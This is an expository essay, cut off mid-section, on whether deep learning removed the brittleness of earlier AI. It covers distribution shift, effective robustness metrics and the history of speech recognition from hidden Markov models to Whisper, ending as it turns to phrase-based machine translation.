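# AI capabilities where deep learning removed most of the earlier brittleness

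## Brittleness, the claim that it always returns, and how to test for its removal

An AI system is brittle if it fails badly on inputs only slightly outside the conditions it was built or trained for. It may match specialists on the cases its makers had in mind, then go wrong on a case that a person would hardly notice was different. Complaints about brittleness go back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which stored a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. Critics now make the same complaint about neural networks, and some hold that every way of building AI brings brittleness back in a new form. Speech transcription, machine translation, object recognition, open-domain question answering and protein structure prediction look like exceptions, since neural networks do well there on material that defeated earlier methods. Whether they are exceptions depends on what brittleness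 means and what would count as removing it.

### Two brittle systems

*SOME EXPERT SYSTEM NEED COMMON SENSE* (McCarthy, 1984) gives an early definition of brittleness. It calls expert systems brittle, meaning that they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and that they "usually don't recognize their own limitations".

His example was MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. MYCIN consisted of rules, each with a pattern and an action. It compared a rule's pattern with the facts in its database, then carried out the action if they matched or tried another rule if they didn't. On the infections it covered, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease.

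McCarthy then described how MYCIN handles a patient with the cholera bacterium in his intestines. The program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of untreated diarrhoea long before the course ended. MYCIN had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for illness or death, so no rule could account for a patient dying in the first week.

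A neural network for reading text contains no hand-written rules of this kind, but it can fail just as oddly. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) reproduces an example from Jia and Liang (2017). A reading system was given a paragraph about Super Bowl quarterbacks and asked which one was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. It correctly answered John Elway. Jia and Liang then added an irrelevant sentence to the paragraph about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean. The network had probably learned to look for a name near words that resemble the question, which works on ordinary paragraphs but fails on this one.

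### Three paradigms

*Next Wave Artificial Intelligence* (Jenkins, Lopresti and Mitchell, 2020) identifies three paradigms, or general ways of building AI systems. From the mid-1950s to the 1980s, people wrote knowledge down by hand as logic and rules. From the 1990s, programmers wrote statistical learning algorithms and trained them on large datasets, often inside a pipeline of separately built stages, each passing its output to the next. Deep learning, which came after, uses neural networks with many layers and adjusts their numerical weights until the outputs fit the training examples.

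*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) explains each shift by the bottleneck it relieved. Getting reliable rules out of experts could take years or even decades. Learning from data avoided that, but people still had to turn raw data into measurements the algorithm could use, such as by recording "large spots on the liver" from an MRI scan. Deep networks take in the image, sound or text directly and learn their own measurements. Dhar counts large pre-trained language models such as GPT-3 as a further paradigm, but they are also deep networks, and the critics' argument applies to them in the same way.

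### The recurring-pattern thesis

The critics argue that none of these changes fixed the underlying problem. Mitchell (2021) writes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that "like all AI systems of the past, deep-learning systems can exhibit brittleness," by which she means unpredictable errors in situations that differ from the training data. Marcus writes that robustness "has eluded the field since the very beginning". Brachman and Levesque (2022), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, describe brittleness as failure on challenges just past the edge of a system's expertise. They recall that everyone knew of it in the expert systems of the 1980s and add that it "applies equally well" to systems trained on extensive data. Together, these statements form the recurring-pattern thesis that every AI paradigm reproduces brittleness in a new form.

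The thesis is strongest as an argument about causes, which runs roughly as follows. People get through unfamiliar situations by common sense, which Brachman and Levesque define as the ability to use everyday experience effectively to pursue ordinary practical goals. Experts rely on this knowledge without being aware of it, so they leave it out when they write rules, which is how Mitchell explains the failure of expert systems. Training on data does not reliably supply it either. A network only has to give correct answers on the training examples, and it can often do so by shortcut learning, which means picking up associations that hold in those examples but yield correct answers for the wrong reasons. More rules or examples will cover more cases, but they don't supply whatever people rely on when no rule or example fits, and such cases keep turning up in an open-ended world.

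Marcus isolates the mechanism with a toy example. A simple network is trained to copy four-digit binary numbers that all end in 0 (0010, 1000, 1010, 0100). It learns to copy these and also copies new numbers that end in 0, such as 1110, but when given 0011 it typically returns 0010. A person sees the rule at once and applies it to the last digit too. The last digit was always 0 in training, and the network keeps producing 0. Nobody would build a product this way, but the example shows how a system that performs perfectly on inputs like its training data can fail when a single digit differs.

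These writers differ in how strongly they claim that brittleness always returns. McCarthy wrote only about expert systems, decades before deep learning became dominant. Mitchell calls it a matter of debate whether more layers and more training data could bring real understanding. Brachman and Levesque are firmer and hold that no quantity of commonsense facts will be enough to solve the problem. Marcus seems to make a concession in his reply to Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, who had argued that general methods plus computing power beat human knowledge. Marcus says Sutton's examples come from "closed-ended" domains: games, object classification and speech recognition. A critic who draws this distinction could accept two of the five apparent exceptions without weakening the argument much. But one of Marcus's illustrations of unreliability is an image classifier that fails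 on a school bus tipped over on a snowy road, so he can't think closed-ended domains are free of the problem.

Some of the evidence in these papers is out of date. Marcus quotes an example in which GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gave seventeen as the number of frogs on a log after two of six had left and three had joined. The causal argument is about any system that learns from examples, so the thesis should not rest on such errors, and a newer model's correct answer would not refute it.

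Because Mitchell's sentence uses the word "can", a single deep network failing in this way makes it true, and plenty have. The stronger claim to test is that in every capability, a new paradigm replaces the old brittleness with new brittleness that is comparably serious. A single capability could refute this claim if earlier methods failed just outside the conditions they were built for, the new method works on the same sort of material without anyone having prepared it for that material, and the failures that remain are not the old problem moved elsewhere.

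The last condition needs care because "in a new form" can be stretched to cover any error. People also mishear words and misread photographs, so if every remaining mistake counts as brittleness, no system or person could be a counterexample and the thesis would be empty. Anyone testing it therefore has to decide beforehand how severe a failure must be and how close to the system's normal operating conditions it must occur. Refuting the thesis for speech would not refute it for planning or robotics, which need their own evidence.

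### Training data and distribution shift

"Home conditions" has a more exact meaning for systems that learn. Researchers treat training data, the examples a system learns from, as draws from a distribution, a source that yields some kinds of example often and others rarely. In-distribution data come from that same source. Researchers usually set some of these data aside before training and test the system on them to get its in-distribution score, or home score. Out-of-distribution data come from a different source. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a system trained on and the data it receives in use.

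A low test error guarantees good performance only on new samples from exactly the same distribution, as *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out. The paper tests models on ordinary changes in the distribution. In one case, models are trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. In another, the test photographs of wildlife come from camera traps at new locations, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. In a third, the test slides of breast cancer tissue come from a hospital that contributed no training data and stains its samples differently.

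Even a shift in the data that people try to avoid can lower a model's accuracy. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that served for years as the standard test of object recognition. Recht and colleagues closely followed the original procedure to build a second test set, ImageNetV2, and models trained on ImageNet score lower on it than on the original. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, estimated that a standard model as accurate as one of the best they tested would lose 8.6 percentage points.

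They also separate natural shifts, which use unmodified images, from synthetic ones, in which researchers alter existing images with noise, blur, artificial fog or tiny hostile changes. Synthetic tests are easy to run, but they are poor predictors of robustness to natural shifts. Among models with some special training, robustness on ImageNetV2, a natural shift, had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to hostile changes. A system's ability to cope with artificial noise is therefore weak evidence that it will cope with images from a new hospital or a new camera.

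### Five questions

Five questions, taken together, decide whether an earlier brittleness has gone.

1. Is the old failure gone on data from sources the system never trained on?
2. How far does error rise there, compared with standard models that have the same home score?
3. How do people do on the same material?
4. Did anyone tune the system to the test?
5. What new failures came in, and can a user see them?

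The opening question is about the particular failure that defeated the earlier paradigm, so neither a general gain in accuracy nor a home score answers it. It has become harder to answer since developers began training on large parts of the web, because few people can say with confidence what such a system has not been trained on. The usual substitute is a zero-shot test, which uses a dataset none of whose examples were used in training. This is much better than a home score, although the web data may still have contained very similar material.

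Human performance matters because the new material may simply be harder. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people classified the original ImageNet photographs and the new ones in ImageNetV2 about equally well, so the machines' lower accuracy on the new set apparently isn't due to harder photographs. A claim of human parity, meaning equal measured error on the same test, holds only for that test and the people who took it. Mitchell notes that the best programs had already passed the measured human score on several well-known language benchmarks, but that the humans were typically crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In her view, those benchmarks test very limited versions of the skills they are named for, and many of them allow shortcuts.

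Tuning a system or a test can make scores misleading in either direction. Scores can be too high if developers train on data that resemble the test, or try many versions of a system and publish the one that scores best. A test built to defeat a particular system can make scores too low. Hendrycks and colleagues made ImageNet-A by downloading many labelled photographs and keeping the ones that a network called ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among stronger models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. The makers of Swag, a test of commonsense inference, filtered it the same way. The best program scored 59% at publication, against 85% for a human expert. Two months later a new language model, BERT, scored 86%. Neither a low score on such a test nor a fast recovery is strong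 evidence about brittleness.

When a system fails in new ways, it matters whether the user can see the failures, as MYCIN already showed. When a physician entered a bacterium that was missing from its database, the program replied "unrecognized response", and the physician knew to look elsewhere. The cholera prescription came with no such warning. McCarthy thought a physician would presumably notice that something was missing, but in that case the patient's safety depended on the physician rather than the program. A paradigm that replaces many visible failures with a few invisible ones, such as hallucination (fluent output that the input or the facts do not support), may have lowered the error rate and still left some users worse off.

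The answers can't be added into a score, because if the old failure persists on unfamiliar sources, the system is still brittle whatever the other answers are. If the old failure is gone, signs of tuning can still invalidate the result, and a serious new failure can mean that the system is now brittle in a different way.

### Effective robustness

To compare a model's robustness with that of standard models, Taori and colleagues measure how well it does on the shifted test relative to what its accuracy on the standard test would lead one to expect. In their example, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second does better on the shifted test by one point, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first, so they would like to call the first more robust.

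To find out what to expect, they took 78 standard models, networks trained on the ordinary ImageNet training set with no special step to make them robust. They plotted each model's home accuracy against its accuracy on the shifted test. On ImageNetV2 the points fall almost exactly on a straight line. Effective robustness is a model's vertical distance from that line:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

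Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted test. β(x) is the shifted-test accuracy that the line gives for a standard-test accuracy of x. ρ is 0 for a model on the line and positive for a model above it.

The line is straight on a particular scale. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it out as

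β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and expit converts it back into an accuracy. Linear regression on the baseline models gives the slope w and the intercept b. A straight line fitted to percentages would eventually predict impossible accuracies, above 100% or below zero.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose w is 1 and the shift divides a standard model's odds of being right by three (so b = −ln 3, about −1.1). A standard model with 75% at home has odds of 3 to 1. On the shifted test these become 1 to 1, or 50%. A standard model with 90% at home has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. Now take three models:

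| Invented model | Home accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Plain loss | Expected from the line | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 75% | 0 |
| B | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 50% | +10 points |
| C | 99% | 97% | 2 points | 97% | 0 |

A and B both lose 15 points, but B does 10 points better than a standard model of its kind would, while A does no better. A is still the better choice for the shifted data. Model C has no effective robustness, yet it gets 97% right on unfamiliar data. An old failure can practically disappear because home accuracy rose, even if ρ stays at zero, so the test measures the failure itself as well as comparing the model with standard ones.

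Measured values of ρ tend to be small. Among the more accurate ImageNet models in the 2020 study, the highest ρ on ImageNetV2 was 2.1 points. That model was trained on 11,000 image categories, compared with 1,000 in the standard set.

A model can have a positive ρ and still be less accurate on the shifted test than the model it was modified from. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the modified model's accuracy on the shifted test minus the original model's. On one set of video frames, networks trained against adversarial pixel changes averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness. The training had lowered their accuracy on the unshifted test so much that they were above the line despite being less accurate on the shifted frames than the original networks.

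### What effective robustness leaves out

The formula's result depends on the line, and therefore on which models and which home test were used to fit it. Shi and colleagues compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned images, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the home test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the home test was drawn from YFCC. A model scores lower on a home test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a lower score on the shifted test, and an ordinary result there looks like extra robustness.

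Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both home scores at once, fitting a plane instead of a line. In a similar comparison on small images, where the usual home test was the CIFAR-10 dataset, ImageNet models appeared to have an advantage of 3.91 points on a re-collected version of that test. Using both home scores reduced the advantage to 0.56. It also shrinks the large gains that earlier papers had reported for CLIP, a method that trains networks on images and their captions. For a system trained on much of the web, the right home test is unclear, and any ρ is suspect until one knows the baseline.

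The choice of shift matters as much. A model can be called robust only to the shifts it was tested on. The 2020 study covers seven natural shifts, and Taori and colleagues say that others would remain a concern even if models solved all seven. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and argues that many popular tests omit the shifts that would hurt a model relying on shortcuts. For example, if a network has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them, new photographs of cows on grass won't reveal this, however carefully they are collected.

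Some pairs of datasets have no trend line to measure from. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and found tight straight-line trends on many pairs, including the satellite images, but not on the hospital slides. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on slides from the new one. An expected accuracy means very little there, and a buyer who saw only the scores from the training hospitals could not tell the good models from the useless ones. The trend can also reverse. In an experiment with coloured digits, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that when enough training labels are wrong, models with higher accuracy on the original test do worse on the shifted one. The normal trend held when training stopped before the network had fitted all the wrong labels.

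The last difficulty, and perhaps the one that matters most to a user, is that averages can hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the tidy line is often an artefact of pooling unlike examples. According to MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting, applied them to data from a second, and looked for examples in the second that the models with the best scores in the first got wrong. After the researchers separated out examples that were merely hard to classify, the rest included coherent groups of cases for which better scores in the first setting no longer went with better results in the second. A speech recogniser could therefore be on or above the line overall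 and still fail on one accent, and nobody would know without scores for that accent.

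## Speech transcription from hidden Markov models to web-trained networks

Almost every system for transcribing continuous speech with a large vocabulary used hidden Markov models when Gales and Young (2008) reviewed them in *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition*. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence of states that can't be observed directly. In speech, the states are pieces of speech sounds, which the recogniser infers from the recording. These systems were useful under the right conditions, and Young (2001), in *Statistical Modelling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)*, already considered the technology mature enough for transcription and for spoken dialogue with computers.

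### The old recogniser, stage by stage

The recogniser first cut the recording into very short frames and reduced each to a list of numbers that engineers had designed. *ASR Context-Sensitive Error Correction Based on Microsoft N-Gram Dataset* (2012) describes a list of 39 numbers, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarise how the sound's energy varies across frequencies and how that pattern changes over time.

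The next stage scored how well each frame fitted each possible speech sound. A sound such as the vowel in "cat" had a few states, roughly its beginning, middle and end, and each state had a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves. The formula in *Keywords Extraction and Sentiment Analysis using Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020) shortens to

P(x | q) = Σₖ cₖ · N(x; μₖ, σₖ²)

where x is the frame's list of numbers and q is the state. Each N is a bell curve in 39 dimensions with mean μₖ and variance σₖ², and cₖ is its weight. Training on transcribed speech sets these values. A state needs several bell curves because speakers pronounce the same sound differently, as *A Critical Review of the Need for Knowledge-Centric Evaluation of Quranic Recitation* (2025) notes.

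The hidden Markov model put the states in order. It assigned one probability to staying in the current state and another to moving to the next, so it could match a drawn-out vowel by staying in that vowel's states for more frames.

A pronunciation dictionary then listed the sounds of every word the recogniser could output. An n-gram language model gave the probability of each word after the few words before it, using counts from a collection of text:

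P(w₄ | w₁, w₂, w₃) = count(w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄) / count(w₁, w₂, w₃)

If "bought some ice" occurs 50 times in the text and "bought some ice cream" occurs 40 times, the probability of "cream" is 0.8.

Finally, the decoder searched for the word sequence W that maximised P(X|W)P(W), where X stands for all the frames. By Bayes' rule, this product is proportional to the probability of W given the recording. The mixtures, states and dictionary supplied P(X|W), and the language model supplied P(W). If the frames fit "I scream" twice as well as "ice cream", but the language model makes "ice cream" a thousand times more likely after "she bought some", the product is 500 times higher for "ice cream", so the decoder correctly chooses it.

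Noise changed the 39 numbers, so bell curves fitted to quiet recordings gave the correct state a low probability, and all the later stages worked from bad scores. An unfamiliar accent could have the same effect. The dictionary could also be wrong for that accent, for example if it listed an "r" at the end of "car" and the speaker didn't pronounce one.

A new word or name that was missing from the dictionary could never appear in the output, however clearly someone said it. The decoder would return known words that sounded similar instead. The language model had a related problem, because it gave zero probability to any word sequence that never appeared in its training text, unless engineers adjusted the counts.

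These problems had remedies, but someone had to anticipate the particular accent, noise or name. Gales and Young wrote that a direct implementation of the basic design would have poor accuracy and "unacceptable sensitivity to changes in operating environment". Practical systems needed many refinements.

### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser is its word error rate. It counts the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that separate the output from a reference transcript, then divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

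WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the recogniser returns "turn of the chicken light now". The output has two substitutions and one insertion, and the spoken sentence has five words, so the word error rate is 3/5, or 60%. If someone says "stop" and the output is "stop the music now", the three insertions are divided by the one word spoken, giving 300%. The rate can exceed 100% because nothing limits the number of insertions. For languages such as Chinese and Japanese, researchers usually count characters instead of words.

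The measure gives every error the same weight, whether or not it changes the meaning. It also counts harmless differences in spelling and format as errors, so researchers standardise both texts before comparing them.

### Neural acoustic models and the 2016 parity claim

Neural networks at first replaced only one stage of the pipeline. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), from four research groups, described the change in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*. A network with many layers took in several frames at once and gave a probability for each hidden Markov state. These probabilities replaced the scores from the Gaussian mixtures. The networks did better than the mixtures on a variety of benchmarks, "sometimes by a large margin". These systems are called hybrids because they kept the rest of the pipeline.

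Microsoft claimed human parity for a system that combined neural networks with hidden Markov models. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports tests on Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. The system's error rate was 5.8%, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers. On CallHome, which has calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.0% and 11.3%. The system used several neural acoustic models, but it still had hidden Markov states, an n-gram model with a vocabulary of 30,500 words, and a decoder. Neural language models then rescored the decoder's 500 best candidates.

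The human figures came from a commercial transcription service, so the parity was with ordinary professional work. Microsoft added the test recordings to a weekly batch without comment, one person transcribed them, and a second person corrected the result. People can do better when they take more care. Xiong and colleagues cite error rates of 4.1 to 4.5% for extremely careful transcription of a different test set that also included Switchboard calls, and 9.6% for quick transcription.

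Microsoft also trained the system on telephone conversations of this kind, so the test speech resembled the training data. The claim may well have been correct for Switchboard, but the result provides little evidence about how brittle the system was on other kinds of speech.

### From sound to text in one network

A hybrid system needs separately built parts that use the same list of speech sounds. End-to-end learning avoids this by training one network to turn sound into text, but training must then work from transcripts that don't mark which audio frames belong to which letters.

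Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) solves this by adding a blank symbol to the alphabet. For each frame, the network gives a probability for every letter and for the blank. Merging adjacent repeated letters and then deleting the blanks turns a path of symbols into text. In *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) give the example of "CC-A-TT" and "-C-A-T-", which both reduce to "CAT" when "-" is the blank. A double letter needs a blank between its two copies, or they would merge.

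Training raises the total probability of all the paths that give the correct text. Take a recording with two frames whose transcript is the single letter A, and suppose the network gives A a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, with the rest going to the blank. Three paths reduce to A:

- AA, with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3
- A-, with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3
- -A, with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

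The total is 0.8, and training adjusts the weights to bring it closer to 1. Nobody has to mark where the letter begins. Real recordings have too many paths to list, but an efficient algorithm computes the sum.

A CTC network can spell names that aren't in any dictionary. But the letter it outputs at one frame doesn't depend on the letters it has already output, so it learns little about which words go together and often needs a separate language model.

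Encoder-decoder networks remove that restriction. The encoder converts the frames into an internal representation. The decoder produces the text one piece at a time and uses attention, a learned weighting, to draw on the most relevant parts of the recording at each step. Each piece also depends on the text so far, so the network learns its own language model. That helps with unclear speech, but the decoder can also produce a likely continuation that has little support in the audio.

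### How Whisper works

Whisper, an encoder-decoder network that OpenAI released in 2022, stood out for its training data. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 680,000 hours of audio collected from the web with existing transcripts, at a time when a typical academic dataset had about 1,000 hours. Whisper's data included 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English and another 125,000 hours of non-English speech paired with English text.

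This is weak supervision, since nobody had checked the transcripts. Other speech recognisers had produced many of them, and the team filtered these out by looking for signs such as text entirely in capitals or without commas. They also dropped most recordings whose language didn't match the transcript.

Whisper handles a recording in these steps:

1. It cuts the audio into 30-second segments.
2. It converts each segment into a spectrogram, which gives the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands. There is a new column every 10 milliseconds, or 3,000 for the segment.
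3. Two small network layers halve the number of columns to 1,500, and a Transformer encoder processes them. A Transformer is a network in which attention relates every position to every other.
4. A Transformer decoder first predicts the language. A marker then tells it whether to transcribe or to translate into English.
5. The decoder predicts the text piece by piece, with times if the user wants them. For a longer recording, these times determine where the next 30-second segment starts.

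Web-trained networks still use a spectrogram designed by people, but they don't need a pronunciation dictionary or a fixed list of words. The decoder can assemble an unfamiliar name from smaller pieces.

Early versions of the network also tended to add a plausible but wrong name for the speaker, because many web transcripts include one. OpenAI removed this behaviour by briefly fine-tuning the network on transcripts without speaker names.

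### Whisper on unfamiliar speech

LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, was the field's standard benchmark. By 2021 the best system had an error rate of 1.4% on the benchmark's clean test set, compared with a measured human rate of 5.8%. But models trained on LibriSpeech did far worse than people on other speech.

Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with one of these models, a version of wav2vec 2.0 with the same error rate on LibriSpeech. Whisper's results are all zero-shot.

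| Test set | LibriSpeech-trained model | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Wall Street Journal (read news) | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Common Voice (volunteers reading) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Switchboard (telephone) | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| CORAAL (African American speakers) | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| CHiME-6 (conversation in homes) | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| AMI meetings, distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% |
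| Average of 13 sets other than LibriSpeech clean | 29.3% | 12.8% |

The two models have the same error rate on LibriSpeech, but Whisper makes less than half as many errors on other tests. This indicates high effective robustness, though the figure may be somewhat overstated because only one of the two models was trained on LibriSpeech. Whisper's lower error rates on the other tests don't depend on which test is used as the baseline.

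Two results limit what can be concluded from the table. Whisper still got more than a third of the words wrong in meetings recorded from a distance. On the Switchboard phone calls, its error rate was more than twice the 5.8% that Microsoft had reported with a system trained for such calls, although the comparison is rough because the two teams scored transcripts differently. Broad training made Whisper much less dependent on familiar recording conditions, but did not make it the best system for every kind of recording.

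Radford and colleagues also compared Whisper with professional transcribers on 25 recordings of broadcasts, phone calls and meetings. Four human services had word error rates a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's, and a fifth, whose transcribers had computer assistance, had a rate 1.15 points lower. Radford and colleagues argue that this comparison is fairer than earlier ones, because people usually take a test without training on its data, whereas a model trained on LibriSpeech is then tested on the same kind of recording.

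Whisper also withstood natural noise well. When the researchers added pub background noise, many of the 14 other models were more accurate than Whisper while the noise was faint, but all were less accurate once it was loud. Whisper is vulnerable, however, to noise designed to fool it. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found that very faint noise of this kind could badly degrade its transcripts or make it output a sentence the attacker chose. Ordinary users are unlikely to encounter such noise by accident.

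### The five questions, with evidence from 2026

Speech recognisers can now mostly handle accented English from adults who speak in full sentences. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven recognisers, including Whisper Large V3, GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Pro, on a benchmark called WildASR. Error rates ranged from 2.2% to 6.8% for non-native English accents and from 0.2% to 2.9% for English speakers aged 50 and over. The recordings came from existing collections, so some of the systems may have been trained on them. The researchers work at Boson AI, which sells voice AI.

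*Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank NatWest, supports this with new recordings of 90 people asking questions about their finances. It compared Scottish, southern English, other British and non-British accents. In ten of the eleven system configurations tested, error rates for the best and worst accent groups differed by between 1.5 and 3.3 percentage points. The exception, a version of Qwen3-ASR that processed the audio in one-second chunks, had an error rate of 22.2% on Scottish speakers and about 13% on everyone else. The same model did not show this large gap when it processed whole recordings.

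Sound quality mattered more than accent in this study. The average error rate was 6.0% on clean recordings, 11.8% with added noise and 28.6% when the researchers simulated poor devices and weak signals together.

The seven systems tested in WildASR still got between 18.2% and 29.4% of words wrong on English-speaking children. Testing on synthetic children's voices would have hidden this, since Whisper's error rate was 21.7% on the real recordings but 3.7% on synthetic versions of the same sentences. Regional Mandarin accents were even harder for six of the systems, which had character error rates between 37.9% and 62.5%. Qwen2-Audio's was 7.5%, and Tay and colleagues think its training data probably covered Chinese more broadly.

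Training coverage also seems to decide which languages a system transcribes well. Whisper's training data included transcribed speech in 75 languages, and its error rate roughly halved for every sixteenfold increase in the hours available for a language. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test, based largely on conversations from YouTube. Most of the researchers are at universities, but some work at Alibaba, whose models are among those tested. The lowest error rate from any system was 9.6% for Vietnamese, 10.8% for Thai, 25.2% for Malay and 51.3% for Moroccan Arabic. On FLEURS, a benchmark of read sentences, the lowest for Malay was 3.9%.

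English speech recognition isn't a solved problem on this evidence either. The best error rates on accented YouTube speech were 7.0% for Indian English and 23.7% for Scottish English. Haq and colleagues found no general Scottish disadvantage, but their speakers were reading short prompts in a quiet room. Spontaneous speech is harder for several reasons, so the Scottish YouTube figure can't be attributed to accent alone.

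Developers of current systems no longer share a baseline test, so how much error rises on other kinds of speech is harder to say than it was for Whisper in 2022. Within WildASR, the rise depends heavily on the type of speech. When Tay and colleagues inserted a few bursts of noise, each under half a second long, between stretches of speech, the average error rate rose from 4.1% to 6.7% on read English and from 19.9% to 87.6% on English conversation.

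Human annotators had an average error rate of only 4.7% on samples from WildASR, so most of the material is intelligible to people. Their error rate on the children's recordings alone may be higher than that average, though probably not high enough to explain the machines' results.

There is now good evidence that some speech recognisers are tuned to the tests. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in a benchmark's own transcripts, which a recogniser that follows the sound should not repeat. They used VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings whose transcripts tend to leave out an audible "thank you, Mr President". Of 11 open models, the six with the best scores reproduced between 18% and 30% of the transcript errors, while every model with a word error rate of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%.

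The effect was weaker for new speakers from the same parliament. For five of the six models, it largely disappeared when the researchers added eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of a clip. The models could transcribe the words correctly but had learned to do something else on recordings that resembled the benchmark. This inflates their scores without necessarily making them worse on ordinary speech, so buyers can learn very little from small differences near the top of a public ranking. Hume AI, where the researchers work, sells voice AI and could gain if buyers distrust the usual rankings. The six models include one from Boson AI but not Whisper, so the finding doesn't undermine Whisper's 2022 results.

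The new failures are most serious on very short speech. On English utterances of fewer than six words, such as "stop" or "how are you", error rates in WildASR ranged from 38.7% to 73.9%. Short reference transcripts exaggerate these rates, since one extra word after "stop" counts as a 100% error. But the systems also added content nobody had said, and some error rates in Japanese and Korean exceeded 100%. Tay and colleagues suggest that the decoder has little sound to work with in a short clip, so its language model fills in a likely continuation. They also suggest that many developers discard very short clips from their training data.

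Some of the new failures also come from settings unrelated to the audio. Gemini 2.5 Pro takes a written instruction along with the recording, and Tay and colleagues tested ten wordings of the same transcription request. The wording hardly mattered for English, but for Chinese-speaking children the error rate varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points.

Users often can't see these errors because the output is fluent. In one WildASR example, "no I can" was transcribed as "no I can't". The consequences are worse when another program acts on the transcript. In the NatWest study, some recognisers turned "60" into "16" or "6", and the assistant then calculated a customer's spending over the wrong number of days and gave the answer with no warning. When a different error garbled the name of a shop, the assistant gave no answer, so the customer could at least try again.

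## Machine translation from phrase tables to neural networks

Early translation programs used rules that linguists and programmers wrote by hand. A typical system looked up each word in a dictionary, parsed the sentence with a grammar of the source language, used transfer rules to turn source structures into target structures, and added the endings the target language required. It could move a verb across any number of words if the parser had found it. But the parser often failed on sentences the grammar's writers hadn't foreseen, and every word with several senses needed rules for choosing between them. Covering a new subject or language pair required writing more rules.

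Statistical systems instead learned from parallel text, which is documents paired with their human translations. In phrase-based systems, a "phrase" was any short run of words, whether or not it formed a grammatical unit.

### How a phrase-based system worked

The first step was word alignment, since parallel text shows which sentences correspond but not which words. Suppose the training text contains only two pairs, "das Haus" with "the house" and "das Buch" with "the book". A simple alignment method first treats all pairings as equally likely. "Das" occurs with "the" twice but with "house" and "book" only once each, so after one round it translates as "the" with probability 1/2 and as "house" with probability 1/4. "Haus" translates as "house" with probability 1/2. In the next round, "house" therefore links to "Haus" with probability 2/3 and to "das" with probability 1/3. Further rounds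 strengthen the correct links.

The system then collected every short run of source words whose links all led to one run of target words, and stored the pairs in a phrase table with probabilities:

P(target phrase | source phrase) = count(both together) / count(source phrase)

If the system extracted "im Sommer" 100 times, 60 of them paired with "in the summer", that pair got a probability of 0.6. A reordering model penalised translating the source phrases out of order. An n-gram language model, of the kind used in speech recognition, scored the output's fluency.

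Finally, a search program built the translation from left to right. It picked an untranslated source phrase, added one of its translations, and repeated this until it had covered the whole sentence. There were far too many combinations to try them all, so it kept only the best partial translations at each stage. The best were those with the highest weighted sum of the logarithms of their phrase, reordering and language model scores.

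This design had trouble with words that belong together but stand far apart. The German verb "vorschlagen" means "to propose", and in a main clause its first syllable moves to the end:

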